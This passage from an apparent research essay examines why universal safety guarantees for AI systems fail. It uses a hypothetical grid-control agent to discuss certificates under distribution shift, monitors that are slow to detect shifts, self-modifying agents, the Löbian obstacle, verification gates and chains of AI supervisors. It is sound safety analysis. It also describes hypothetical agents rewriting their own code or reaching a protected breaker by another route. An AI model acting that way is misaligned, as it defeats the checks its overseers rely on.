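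Gokavarapu and colleagues also show by example that a small shift in inputs can accompany a large change in risk. In the source, every outcome is 0, so a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no errors. In the target, the inputs move by at most an arbitrarily small ρ, but every outcome becomes 1, so the same predictor is always wrong. The example is designed to break the first assumption, and it works even if the inputs don't move at all. Comparing the grid's readings this year with last year's therefore cannot rule out a conditional shift.

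### How certificates fared under shift

Statistical certificates usually state which distribution they cover. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that judge the safety of other models' answers. The certified distribution may include adversarial prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. But changing the model that writes the answers, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts changes the distribution, and the certificate then needs recalculating from a new labelled sample.

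Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured what happens if nobody does this. They studied selective predictors, which answer when they seem reliable enough and otherwise abstain, for example by passing the case to a person. The predictors had to identify what users wanted from a short request, and some requests were out of scope, fitting none of the available categories. The researchers certified the predictors at a target precision of 90 per cent, so at least nine in ten of the answers given should be right. They then tested five trained models under 11 scenarios, with 30 repetitions for each model.

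The first kind of shift raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25 per cent in the original data. At 30 per cent, precision under the old certificate fell to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting the data with the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5 per cent, but the predictors then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated proportions, they answered 68.7 per cent, but precision was 86.7 per cent, still below the target.

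The second kind was a conditional shift, in which the researchers turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the shift is not visible in the inputs. At a severity of 5 per cent, newly labelled data restored precision to 91.3 per cent, and the predictors answered 51.7 per cent of requests. At 10 per cent, no repetition produced a certificate, so the predictors abstained on every request.

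A monitor that labelled 5 per cent of the traffic was slow to detect such changes. At a severity of 2.5 per cent, it detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time. With a similar delay in monitoring the grid agent, a blackout could spread before the shift was detected.

Monitors can do much better when they suit the kind of shift. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options. A statistical test on the models' choices detected 95 to 99 per cent of label shifts that monitors of confidence and of inputs had missed. The researchers also certified thresholds for abstaining, with a target error rate of 10 per cent, and tested them in shifted environments. With their best risk score, the error rate exceeded the target in three to five of 27 tests. They state that "no such guarantee is possible for unseen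 shifts" and report only how often violations occurred.

A certificate can also fail completely while the system still looks accurate. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated classifiers of network traffic to output a set of labels that would include the true one at least 90 per cent of the time. On traffic from another dataset, the sets never included the true label in any of the 12 configurations, even though the classifier's top prediction was right in up to 78 per cent of cases. Between 96 and 100 per cent of the sets were empty, so an operator would at least have seen that something was wrong.

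Some certified limits still hold, or nearly hold, on data their guarantee doesn't cover. *CARE* (2026) limits how often AI summaries of medical records leave out important information. When its developers applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, the violation rate stayed within the limit of 15 per cent in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5 per cent in the other. The original thresholds had left a safety margin wide enough to offset most of the shift between datasets. Without a bound on the shift, though, nobody can tell in advance whether a margin is wide enough.

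The amount of new data needed grows quickly when each environment requires its own certificate. Priye and colleagues calculate that a single certificate for a target precision of 90 per cent needs 179 examples if the true error rate is 5 per cent and the developers want an 80 per cent chance of obtaining it. Fifty certificates that must all hold at once need 450 examples each, or 13,407 each if the true error rate is 9 per cent. A government that wanted to certify the grid agent separately for 50 kinds of weather might wait decades for 450 examples of the rarest kind. A limit on blackouts would also be far stricter than the targets in these calculations.

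### Repeating the check on a power grid

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) studies this problem on simulated power grids. Operators want a grid to survive the loss of any single line, a requirement known as N-1 security. Fully simulating every possible outage after each decision takes too long, so operators use a fast approximation to decide which full simulations to skip.

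One can use past data to calibrate which outages to skip, so that at most 15 per cent of those skipped would overload another line. Manoharan tested such a guarantee on three public models of transmission systems while increasing the load. It held on the model with 300 buses (points where lines meet). On the models with 118 and 1,354 buses, 50 to 86 per cent of the skipped outages would have caused an overload. When the largest system was under stress, the approximation predicted no overload for 97 per cent of a group of outages that all caused one.

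Manoharan also tested a feedback shift on the 300-bus system by replacing a simple rule for sharing out generation with a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible outages. The loads stayed the same, but the share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30 to 61 per cent. The certificate calibrated under the old rule then exceeded its limit, reaching 16.6 per cent.

Manoharan's alternative collects new evidence for every decision. It draws a random sample of the possible outages, simulates them in full, and uses the results to decide which of the rest are safe enough to skip. If the approximation is poor, the method skips fewer outages. Under the cost-minimising controller, only 4.3 per cent of the outages it skipped would have caused an overload, but it simulated 84 per cent of all outages in full. In the main experiments, it avoided between 29 and 75 per cent of the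 simulations.

This guarantee holds under any shift because the sample comes from the same set of outages that the guarantee covers. But it only puts an upper limit on the share of skipped outages that are dangerous, so any particular one could still be dangerous. With 90 per cent confidence and no failures in the sample, a limit of 15 per cent requires 15 simulated outages, while a limit of one in a million requires 2.3 million. The largest system has only 1,751 lines to test, so the operator would have to simulate every outage to meet the stricter limit. The method also assumes that the full simulation is accurate, checks only for overloads, and leaves out events such as the loss of two lines at once.

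Another approach is to check whether an old certificate is still usable. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), a controller compares each certificate with an upper bound on how much the risk may have risen since the evidence was collected. If a setting was certified at a risk of 1 per cent and the permitted risk is 3 per cent, the controller can use it until this bound reaches 2 percentage points. If no certified setting qualifies, the controller uses its largest safety margin. This works well for gradual changes, but the bound must be valid, and a sudden, unexpected change could exceed it.

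### Guarantees over many environments

Supporters of proof can reply that a guarantee need not be limited to one environment. It can cover a large set E of them:

*For every environment e in E and every time t up to T, system S causes no catastrophe.*

Such a guarantee is called robust, and E is called the uncertainty set. If a catastrophe can't be ruled out, designers can choose the policy π that minimises the worst risk in the set, max<sub>e∈E</sub> R(π, e). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a textbook treatment of sequential decisions, defines the set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. If a line has failed in three of 1,000 storms, for example, E might include every failure probability from 0.06 to 0.9 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval.

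The reply is right that a proof can cover infinitely many environments, as the proof about the forecasting program does. But that proof concerns only the program's commands. Whether a command causes a blackout depends on the grid that receives it, so a proof about blackouts has to restrict the environments it covers.

Enlarging E can never improve the guarantee, because the worst case in a larger set is at least as bad. It can also leave the agent with no safe action. Suppose that opening breaker 12 causes a cascade in one environment, leaving it closed causes a cascade in another, and the agent's readings are the same in both. Either action then fails in one of the environments. Choosing between the two with equal probability minimises the worst-case risk, which is still 50 per cent.

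More often there is a safe action, but it reduces performance. Suppose a line can carry 500 megawatts at 35°C and 400 megawatts at 50°C. If E includes days of 50°C, an agent that cannot measure the temperature must keep the load below 400 megawatts all year. With a thermometer, it could use the full capacity on cooler days. The performance lost by guaranteeing safety over a large set therefore depends heavily on how well the agent can tell the environments in it apart. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves the related result that an agent that performs close to the best possible level under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent without such a model can still avoid one kind of harm, for example by never acting, but it would be of little use for running a grid.

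*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off in power-system planning, where too large a set leads to unnecessary investment and too small a set may leave out what happens. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) argues that worst-case methods need not be overly cautious, because designers can vary the size of the set, see how much performance they lose with each increase in robustness, and choose accordingly. This is a sensible way to choose a level of protection, but it doesn't establish that the real environment is inside the chosen set.

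A robust guarantee may provide nothing outside the set of scenarios it was proved for. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) calls classical robust guarantees "all-or-nothing" because they ensure the same level of performance everywhere inside the set and ensure nothing outside it. In one of its experiments, every test scenario fell outside the set, so the guarantee applied to none of them.

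Designers could instead include many theories of the environment, give each a prior probability, and update these probabilities with observations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a bound on the risk of harm for this approach. Each theory's current probability is multiplied by the risk of harm it predicts for a proposed action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the largest of these products divided by δP\*, where P\* is the prior probability of the true theory.

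This bound also weakens as the set of theories grows. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, dividing by δP\* multiplies the largest product by 20,000, so guaranteeing a risk below one in a million would require that product to be below 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. More importantly, the proof requires the true theory to be in the set. If it is missing, P\* is zero and there is no bound, however much data the overseer collects.

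### Events outside the set

No amount of data can show that E contains every future environment. Even if the grid's records for the past 50 years fit E perfectly, they are equally consistent with a future that stays inside E and one that leaves it next year, for example because a software update makes millions of electric cars start charging in the same second.

Statistics can help only with an added assumption, such as that each year is an independent draw from the same distribution. Under that assumption, 50 years without an event outside E would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual probability of one is below about 6 per cent. That is a weak guarantee for a national grid. New technology, a changing climate and the agent's own decisions also make it doubtful that future years will resemble past ones.

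An alarm for unfamiliar conditions would reduce the danger if the agent could switch to a safe mode in time. But the alarm can respond only to differences that appear in its measurements. It might detect a record temperature, but not a weaker cable that gives normal readings or a coordinated attack that forges them. Relying on the alarm also requires separate evidence that it will detect kinds of events that nobody has seen.

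The case for a particular E therefore cannot rest on the data alone. Physical laws exclude some environments, and engineers can exclude others by design, for example by disconnecting the control network from the internet. These arguments can strongly support specific assumptions about the grid, but they do not cover everything that might happen to it. Engineers can also add each new kind of event to E after it occurs, but that would be too late if the event were a catastrophe.

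## Why a certificate does not carry over to a changed system

A certificate can stop applying when the system changes, even if its surroundings stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) lists four parts that an agent can alter as it works: its model (the trained network), its memory, its tools and its workflow (how it organises the steps of a task). Developers can also change these parts, for example by retraining the model.

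### Which changes void a certificate

The old certificate remains true of the old version. Whether it also covers the new one depends on what the proof relied on.

| Change | Example on the grid | When the old certificate still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Engineers retrain the agent on last winter's data | If the proof did not depend on the network's weights |
| New tool | The agent gains control of large batteries | If the proof covers everything the tool can do |
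| Memory | The agent stores notes on past faults and consults them | If the proof covers every possible content of the memory |
| Self-modification | The agent rewrites its own scheduling code | If the proof covers the rule by which it makes changes |

Suppose a separate device sits between the agent and breaker 12 and blocks every command to open the breaker. A proof that the agent cannot open this breaker relies only on the device and the wiring, so it holds however often engineers retrain the agent. The proof fails if the agent gains a tool that reaches the breaker by another route.

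Test results carry over less easily. If the old version passed 100,000 tests, the developers must either give a further argument that the new version behaves similarly or run the tests again.

A proof can cover a system that modifies itself, but it must treat the system's current code as part of the data that changes as the system runs. The earlier proof that the forecasting program never opens a breaker assumed that the program cannot change its own code. Without that assumption the proof fails, because the program could add an OPEN instruction to its code.

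### How small risks add up

Each new version brings a new chance of failure. Suppose the grid agent causes a catastrophe in year t with probability δ<sub>t</sub>, independently of other years, and that each δ<sub>t</sub> is below 1. The chance that it gets through T years is

(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − δ<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − δ<sub>T</sub>)

The chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the sum δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub> + … is finite:

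1. Since 1 − x is at most e<sup>−x</sup>, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks so far. If that sum grows without limit, the product approaches zero.
2. If the sum is finite, there is a year after which the remaining risks add up to less than ½. The agent then has more than an even chance of surviving all those later years. It also has a positive chance of surviving the finitely many years before them.

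At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of going 100 years without a catastrophe, 37 per cent for 1,000 years and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000.

Setting the permitted risk in year t to δ<sub>t</sub> = δ/(t(t + 1)) avoids this decline. Because δ<sub>t</sub> equals δ/t − δ/(t + 1), the intermediate terms cancel when we add up the years, and the total never exceeds δ. With δ = 1 per cent, the agent has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing. However, the permitted risk falls from 0.5 per cent in the first year to about one in a million in the hundredth. Supporting the last figure by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure.

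The total risk over many years is never more than the sum of the yearly risks, but it may be much smaller if the years are not independent. Suppose the only source of risk is a 0.1 per cent chance that the original design contains a flaw that causes a blackout every year. The risk of a blackout is then 0.1 per cent in any given year and also 0.1 per cent over 1,000 years.

An infinite sum may also matter only in theory. If the risk in year t is 0.1 per cent divided by t, the sum is infinite and the agent will eventually fail, but its chance of survival would take about 10<sup>301</sup> years to fall to one half. This rules out a universal guarantee, but a government need not worry about a risk that small.

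Li and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to long tasks. If each step has at least a 95 per cent chance of being correct when all earlier steps were correct, a run of 13 steps has at least a 51 per cent chance of containing no errors. A designer who wants at least an even chance of no errors between checks therefore has to check every 13 steps, which means eight checks in a 100-step task. If each check repairs an existing error 99 per cent of the time, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent. A single check at the end would leave an error at most 1 per cent of the time, but it would come too late if the agent had caused a blackout at step 20.

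### The persistence theorem

An operator would like to know before an update whether the new version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita proves a limit on predicting this, using the following definitions and assumptions:

- An update rule is an algorithm that turns any program into its next version. If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
- Safety depends only on the function that a program computes.
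- A silent program (one with no output) is unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program, Q, has an unsafe next version.

The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes its safety status. A program that is unsafe both before and after the update has the same status.

The proof reuses the program from the proof of Rice's theorem. This program runs M on w and behaves like Q if M halts. If M halts, the program is safe now but unsafe after the update. If M never halts, the program produces no output and is therefore unsafe before and after. An algorithm that could always tell whether the update changes a program's safety would therefore solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita presents this as Rice's theorem applied to the effect of the update.

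The third assumption excludes plain prohibitions, such as "never open breaker 12", because a silent program satisfies them. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the simplest kind of safety rule.

The proof is easy to repair. Suppose an update replaces every command to send a test signal with a command to open breaker 12. Consider the program "run M on w, then send a test signal". Before the update, it obeys the prohibition whether or not M halts. After the update, it opens the breaker if and only if M halts, so no algorithm can predict for every such program whether the breaker will open.

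The repaired theorem also supports Gumbau Mezquita's claim that even for systems already known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, because every program in the repaired proof is safe before the update. The original theorem does not support this claim, because its proof needs programs that may be unsafe from the start. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one will be unsafe.

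### Whether a certified system has to stop changing

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, which the paper classes as narrow rather than general AI. That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem concerns an algorithm that must handle every program, while a developer needs a proof about one sequence of versions.

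A counterexample satisfies all the original assumptions. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every request and never answers "open breaker 12". The update changes the answer "test" to "open breaker 12", adds one to any numerical answer, and leaves other answers alone. A program that never answers is unsafe, and remains so after the update. A program that always answers "test" is safe, but the update makes it unsafe. If a program answers 1 to every request, its later versions answer 2, 3, 4 and so on, so no two versions compute the same function. Every version is still safe because adding one to a number gives another number, and this single proof covers the whole endless sequence.

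Developers can apply the reasoning in this trivial example to serious systems. If every permitted update preserves some property that implies safety, one proof covers all future versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting updates to a fixed set of transformations can avoid the theorem, and describes this as giving up some capacity for self-improvement. The loss is small if the limit only bans removing the device that protects breaker 12, but large if it bans retraining.

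The division between narrow and general systems is also doubtful, since under the paper's definition even a program that can run any other program would be narrow. Such a program is as general as a program can be, but the function it computes never changes, because the programs it runs are inputs. An agent that learns by writing to its memory would also be narrow if the memory counts as an input, because its function would not change either.

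The paper's argument about repeated testing is more convincing. Suppose version t of a system handles inputs 0 to t correctly and all larger inputs wrongly, and inspectors test it on exactly the inputs 0 to t. Every version then passes all its tests but is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to all "bounded verification schemes", but defines these as schemes that judge a system only by its behaviour on finitely many inputs. An inspector who reads the code could see the rule that makes larger inputs fail.

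Checking also takes time, and a new version that starts work immediately will run without a certificate until the check finishes. Gumbau Mezquita proposes halting the system until then. Operators can't halt a power grid, but they could keep the old version running until they have approved the new one, provided that the old certificate still holds for the grid.

### Requiring a proof for every change

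Developers can prove that the first version of a system is safe and design it so that it cannot install a new version without a proof that the new version is safe and keeps this same requirement. If the proof checker is sound and nothing can bypass it, then every version is safe by mathematical induction, with each update as one step.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a self-improving system of this general kind. The machine's initial software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its environment, along with a utility function that measures how well it is doing. It systematically searches pairs of programs and proofs until it finds a proof that running the program to rewrite its software will increase its expected utility. According to *2006* (2007), a short account of the design, a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher if the proof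 shows this is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal with respect to the machine's utility function, within the limits that Gödel's theorem sets on what the machine can prove. A machine that scored the grid only by its running costs could adopt a program that provably lowered those costs but caused blackouts. To guarantee safety, the designers would have to make it part of the utility function or a separate condition on every rewrite. The axioms about the environment would also have to be true.

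Researchers who build self-improving agents usually rely on tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code and produce a growing tree of versions. Earlier methods mostly built on the versions with the highest benchmark scores, but the paper found that a version's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants can improve.

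### The Löbian obstacle

The scheme becomes harder if the agent has to trust the reasoning of its successors. Suppose the grid agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to install a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee which actions the successor will choose, so it can't check them one by one. It would need to prove in T that any action provably safe in T is actually safe.

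Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any useful T. The theorem applies to formal systems that are strong enough for arithmetic, and concerns any statement φ. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. The proof uses Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ.
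3. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "opening every breaker at once is safe". If the agent could prove in T that all safety proofs in T are correct, it could prove in T that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ. T would also prove that every other disastrous action is safe. So if T proves only true statements, the agent cannot justify its trust in the successor this way.

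Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for agents whose properties "tile", meaning that each version of the agent passes them on to the next.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by choosing a successor that uses a weaker formal system. If T<sub>1</sub> consists of T<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that T<sub>0</sub> proves nothing false, an agent reasoning in T<sub>1</sub> can approve a successor reasoning in T<sub>0</sub>. That successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

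The obstacle matters less if people keep the proof checker outside the agent. Inspectors who accept proofs in T already assume that T is sound and can apply that assumption to every new version, so the agent doesn't have to prove it. An agent can also approve a successor that uses a specific safety check, such as scanning code for a forbidden instruction, if T can prove that the check is sound. The difficulty arises when an agent must approve, on its own authority, a successor that may act on any proof in T.

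Another partial solution replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to study agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in.

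Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with one action for every possible observation. If results depend only on what the agent does, and not on whether it modified itself to do it, then any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot work out all its future actions in advance. They want a result in which the agent trusts its later decisions without knowing what they will be.

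Their most developed theorem achieves this for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but it needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent can accurately estimate the value of a future decision before it knows what that decision will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the limits on self-modification as "obviously severe".

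Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent has no positive reason to change itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so. Because the theorem concerns how the agent makes decisions, it would preserve an unsafe goal as well as a safe one. Abram Demski has since turned to modelling when people should trust the conclusions of an AI system whose knowledge grows separately from theirs, according to his profile from MATS, a research training programme.

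### Classifiers and proofs as gates

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of gate that control which changes a self-improving system may make. A classifier uses some features of a proposed change to predict whether the change is safe. A verification gate accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe.

Let δ<sub>n</sub> be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if the proposal is unsafe, and a<sub>n</sub> the probability that it does so if the proposal is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all δ<sub>n</sub> to be finite, so that the total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all a<sub>n</sub> to be infinite, so that the system can keep changing.

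The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any set of features that occurs among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. In the simplest case, no set of features is more than R times as likely among safe changes as among unsafe ones. Then a<sub>n</sub> is at most Rδ<sub>n</sub>, so if the δ<sub>n</sub> have a finite sum, the a<sub>n</sub> do too. The general proof allows this ratio to be unlimited and uses a standard inequality to show that

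a<sub>n</sub> ≤ Cδ<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup>

where C and β depend on how much the two groups differ, and β is between 0 and 1. If δ<sub>n</sub> shrinks at least as fast as 1/n<sup>p</sup> for some p above 1, and the two groups are not too different, β can be chosen so that the a<sub>n</sub> have a finite sum.

The shrinking budget δ/(t(t + 1)) is of this kind, with p = 2. Suppose a classifier gives each change a normally distributed score, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. With one proposal a year and a total risk budget of 1 per cent, even the best such classifier would accept only about 0.2 changes ever, on average, even if every proposal were safe, so it would probably never accept any.

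The exception is when δ<sub>n</sub> shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n ln<sup>2</sup> n). Its sum is still finite, but Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier might then accept infinitely many safe changes. For a finite number of proposals, a separate bound applies to every schedule. With the same scores, a million safe proposals and a total of 1 for the δ<sub>n</sub>, a classifier can accept at most about 87 on average, while a gate that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000. A total of 1 is also a generous allowance for catastrophic risk, and with a total of 0.01 the classifier's limit falls to about two.

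The separation between the groups may be much smaller in practice. Scrivens reports that a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three physical systems. At 0.09, a classifier that accepted one in a million unsafe changes would accept only about 1.6 in a million safe ones.

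The proposed verification gate starts from a version known to be safe by some margin. Suppose this version keeps every line at least 50 megawatts below its limit in a fixed list of scenarios, and moving its parameters by a distance d changes no line's load by more than 1,000d megawatts. Any version less than 0.05 away is then also safe in those scenarios. The gate is fast because it only has to measure the distance, and it never accepts an unsafe change if the margin and the factor of 1,000 are correct.

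This distance check is also a yes-or-no rule based on a feature of the change. The theorem does not apply to it because only safe changes have distances below 0.05, which violates the overlap assumption. A classifier using the same distance would do equally well, so the advantage comes from knowing a region that contains no unsafe changes. A proof is one way to gain that knowledge.

The gate can accept an unlimited number of changes, but that doesn't mean the system can improve without limit. All the versions it accepts lie close to the original, and Scrivens counts safe changes whether or not they make the system better. To move further from the original, developers have to certify a new starting point and measure its margin. Under the proved limits, they may have to do this often. Scrivens's formula allows about 3.5 training steps before a network of GPT-2's size leaves the safe region,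 and 2.3 for one with the dimensions of a seven-billion-parameter model.

Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2 itself, a language model with 124 million parameters, by varying 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The gate accepted an estimated 35.2 per cent of safe changes.

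These results do not amount to a certificate. Scrivens estimated how fast perplexity can change from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five, but did not prove that the result is an upper limit. Without that proof, 50 successes show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 6 per cent of such changes are unsafe. Scrivens reports unconditional guarantees only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters. Perplexity also hardly changed inside the region, and does not measure whether a model's answers are harmful.

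### AI systems that check each other

If a changing system is too complex for people to check, another AI system might check it, and a third might check the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that however many supervisors are added, the top one remains uncertified. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them is itself a general, self-modifying AI whose future reliability no algorithm can certify.

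The argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself and has to understand everything the system below it might do. A proof checker does neither, because its code is short and fixed, and the agent or its developers find the proof. The chain then ends with a program that people can inspect.

The regress is a more serious problem when the supervisors give opinions instead of proofs. Suppose each of three AI supervisors misses 1 per cent of dangerous updates. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous update in a million, but if they had similar training and share the same blind spot, all three may miss the same 1 per cent. Adding supervisors also cannot make up for missing information. Li and colleagues show that if two situations leave identical records but only one is dangerous, any monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both.

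## The combined argument and how far it reaches

Each limit described so far blocks one way of supporting a universal guarantee. Together they form an argument with five premises:

1. An advanced AI system is too expressive or too large for exact checking.
2. The evidence about its behaviour is incomplete.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the environments it will meet.
4. Both the system and its environments change.
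5. A catastrophe leaves no room for error.

The conclusion is that nobody can justify a universal guarantee for such a system.

### Theorems, empirical claims and judgements

Premise 1 rests partly on theorems about whole classes of systems. No algorithm can classify every program correctly, and exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard. But the claim that a particular grid agent is too large to check is empirical. It depends on the agent's design and the available tools, and both could improve.

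Premise 2 also combines a mathematical result, which determines how small a failure rate a given number of tests can rule out, with the empirical question of whether other evidence can fill the gap. Touzet and colleagues add that nobody can directly test some catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, and that it is very difficult to identify which measurements would indicate how likely such an event is.

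Premise 3 is empirical. Anyone can describe every possible input to a program that adds two ten-digit numbers. A complete list is much less plausible for a national grid, since engineers in 1970 had no reason to include millions of electric cars charging at once. Premise 4 is also empirical. Developers control whether they update the agent, but not whether customers buy new appliances.

Premise 5 is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. *The Alignment Trap*, by Jasper Yao, supports it with a tool from risk engineering called an F-N curve, which limits the frequency F of accidents that kill N people. A typical limit is F × N<sup>α</sup> ≤ k, where α is at least 1. With α = 1 and k = 0.01, an accident that kills 100 people may happen at most once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 10,000 at most once in a million years. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths grows but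 stays above zero for any finite number, so a demand for zero risk needs a further argument.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly sorts the premises of an argument Yampolskiy made on a podcast. For example, it labels the claim that existential risks allow no second chance "factual" and the claim that AI systems will eventually modify themselves "forecast." Another premise is that permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Safety doesn't require that much, because the grid agent could have a thousand bugs in its forecasts and displays without any that cause a blackout.

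### How the limits act together

Developers who escape one limit usually meet another. The government could change its plans for the grid agent in several ways:

| Change | What becomes easier | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the trained agent with a short list of fixed rules | Inspectors can prove how it uses each breaker | It may miss ways of stopping a cascade that a more capable agent would find |
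| Cover only days below 40°C with at most two failed lines | The proof has fewer cases to handle | The guarantee lapses in extreme heat and severe storms, when the grid may need it most |
| Freeze the agent's code and memory | The certificate still describes the agent in use | New power stations and new habits change the grid around it |
| Ask a person to approve every command | People can catch some of the agent's mistakes | A cascade may spread before anyone answers |
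| Accept a small probability of failure | Tests can support the claim | Some risk remains, and the tests may not resemble actual use |

Removing one source of risk leaves the others in place. Let a be the yearly probability that the agent causes a blackout under the conditions its proof is meant to cover. Let b be the yearly probability that the grid leaves those conditions, and c the yearly probability that an unnoticed change to the agent means the proof no longer applies. The yearly risk of a blackout caused by the agent is at most a + b + c. If b and c are both 1 in 1,000, reducing a from 1 in 1,000,000 to zero lowers this limit only from 0.2001 to 0.2 per cent.

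*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that, in a formal model with an attacker and a defender, an AI without situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of the situation in which people will use its answers) cannot give the defender the most help possible without also doing the most harm possible. On the grid, an honest answer to "Which two lines should we guard most closely?" would also help a saboteur. More information can reduce this tradeoff. In some of the paper's cases, an AI that reveals only selected information gives the defender as much help as possible and the attacker none.

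Gumbau Mezquita argues that a single obstacle, which the paper calls the "Expressivity Invariant", explains every failed escape. On this view, any system expressive enough to count as AGI is too expressive for an algorithm to certify, and each attempt to avoid the problem moves it elsewhere. Containment methods, such as isolating the system or limiting how far ahead it plans, each give up the system's freedom to change itself, a fixed limit on checking time, or the exactness of the guarantee.

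This classification is useful, but expressivity does not explain the whole table. Inspectors can predict everything a timer will do if it disconnects a line every night at midnight, yet the timer could still cause a blackout if so many people started charging their cars overnight that the grid needed the line. Some trades also give up much more than others. Blocking the agent's access to breaker 12 gives up nothing if the agent never needs to open it.

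### What follows for an open-ended system

Read literally, the universal guarantee is false for every grid agent that does its job:

1. A useful agent sends commands. Suppose that it closes breaker 7 in response to certain readings.
2. In some conceivable environment, the readings are the same but a repair crew has connected breaker 7 to the wrong line, so that closing it starts a cascade.
3. The agent causes a blackout in that environment, so it does not satisfy "for every environment".

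An agent that never sends a command is exempt from this argument only if the specification ignores harm from doing nothing, and such an agent would be useless. The argument doesn't rely on the halting problem, and it applies even to an agent that inspectors understand completely.

A supporter of the guarantee could reply that only environments that will actually occur should count. The guarantee may then be true, but justifying it requires reasons to believe that nobody will connect breaker 7 wrongly and that nothing else will turn a harmless command into a harmful one. Each of these reasons is an assumption about the environment, so the guarantee is conditional.

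The strongest conclusion is therefore that no unconditional guarantee is available for an open-ended system, meaning one that acts in surroundings nobody has fully described. Premise 3 alone establishes this. The premises about size, evidence and change also make conditional guarantees harder to obtain, and the premise about catastrophe explains why people care about the remaining gap.

It does not follow that nobody can ever determine whether the agent is safe. That step confuses two statements:

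- It is not the case that the agent is safe in every environment.
- In every environment, nobody can show that the agent is safe.

The first can be true while the second is false, because an agent may fail on a grid with a wrongly connected breaker and still be provably safe on the grid as built. An inspector can check the wiring. The argument also doesn't rule out showing that an agent is unsafe, since one example of a blackout is enough.

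### Unprovable and unsafe

A system can also be safe without anyone being able to prove it. The program that opens breaker 12 if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis was just as harmless before the hypothesis was proved in November 2026 as it was afterwards, but until then no one knew that it was.

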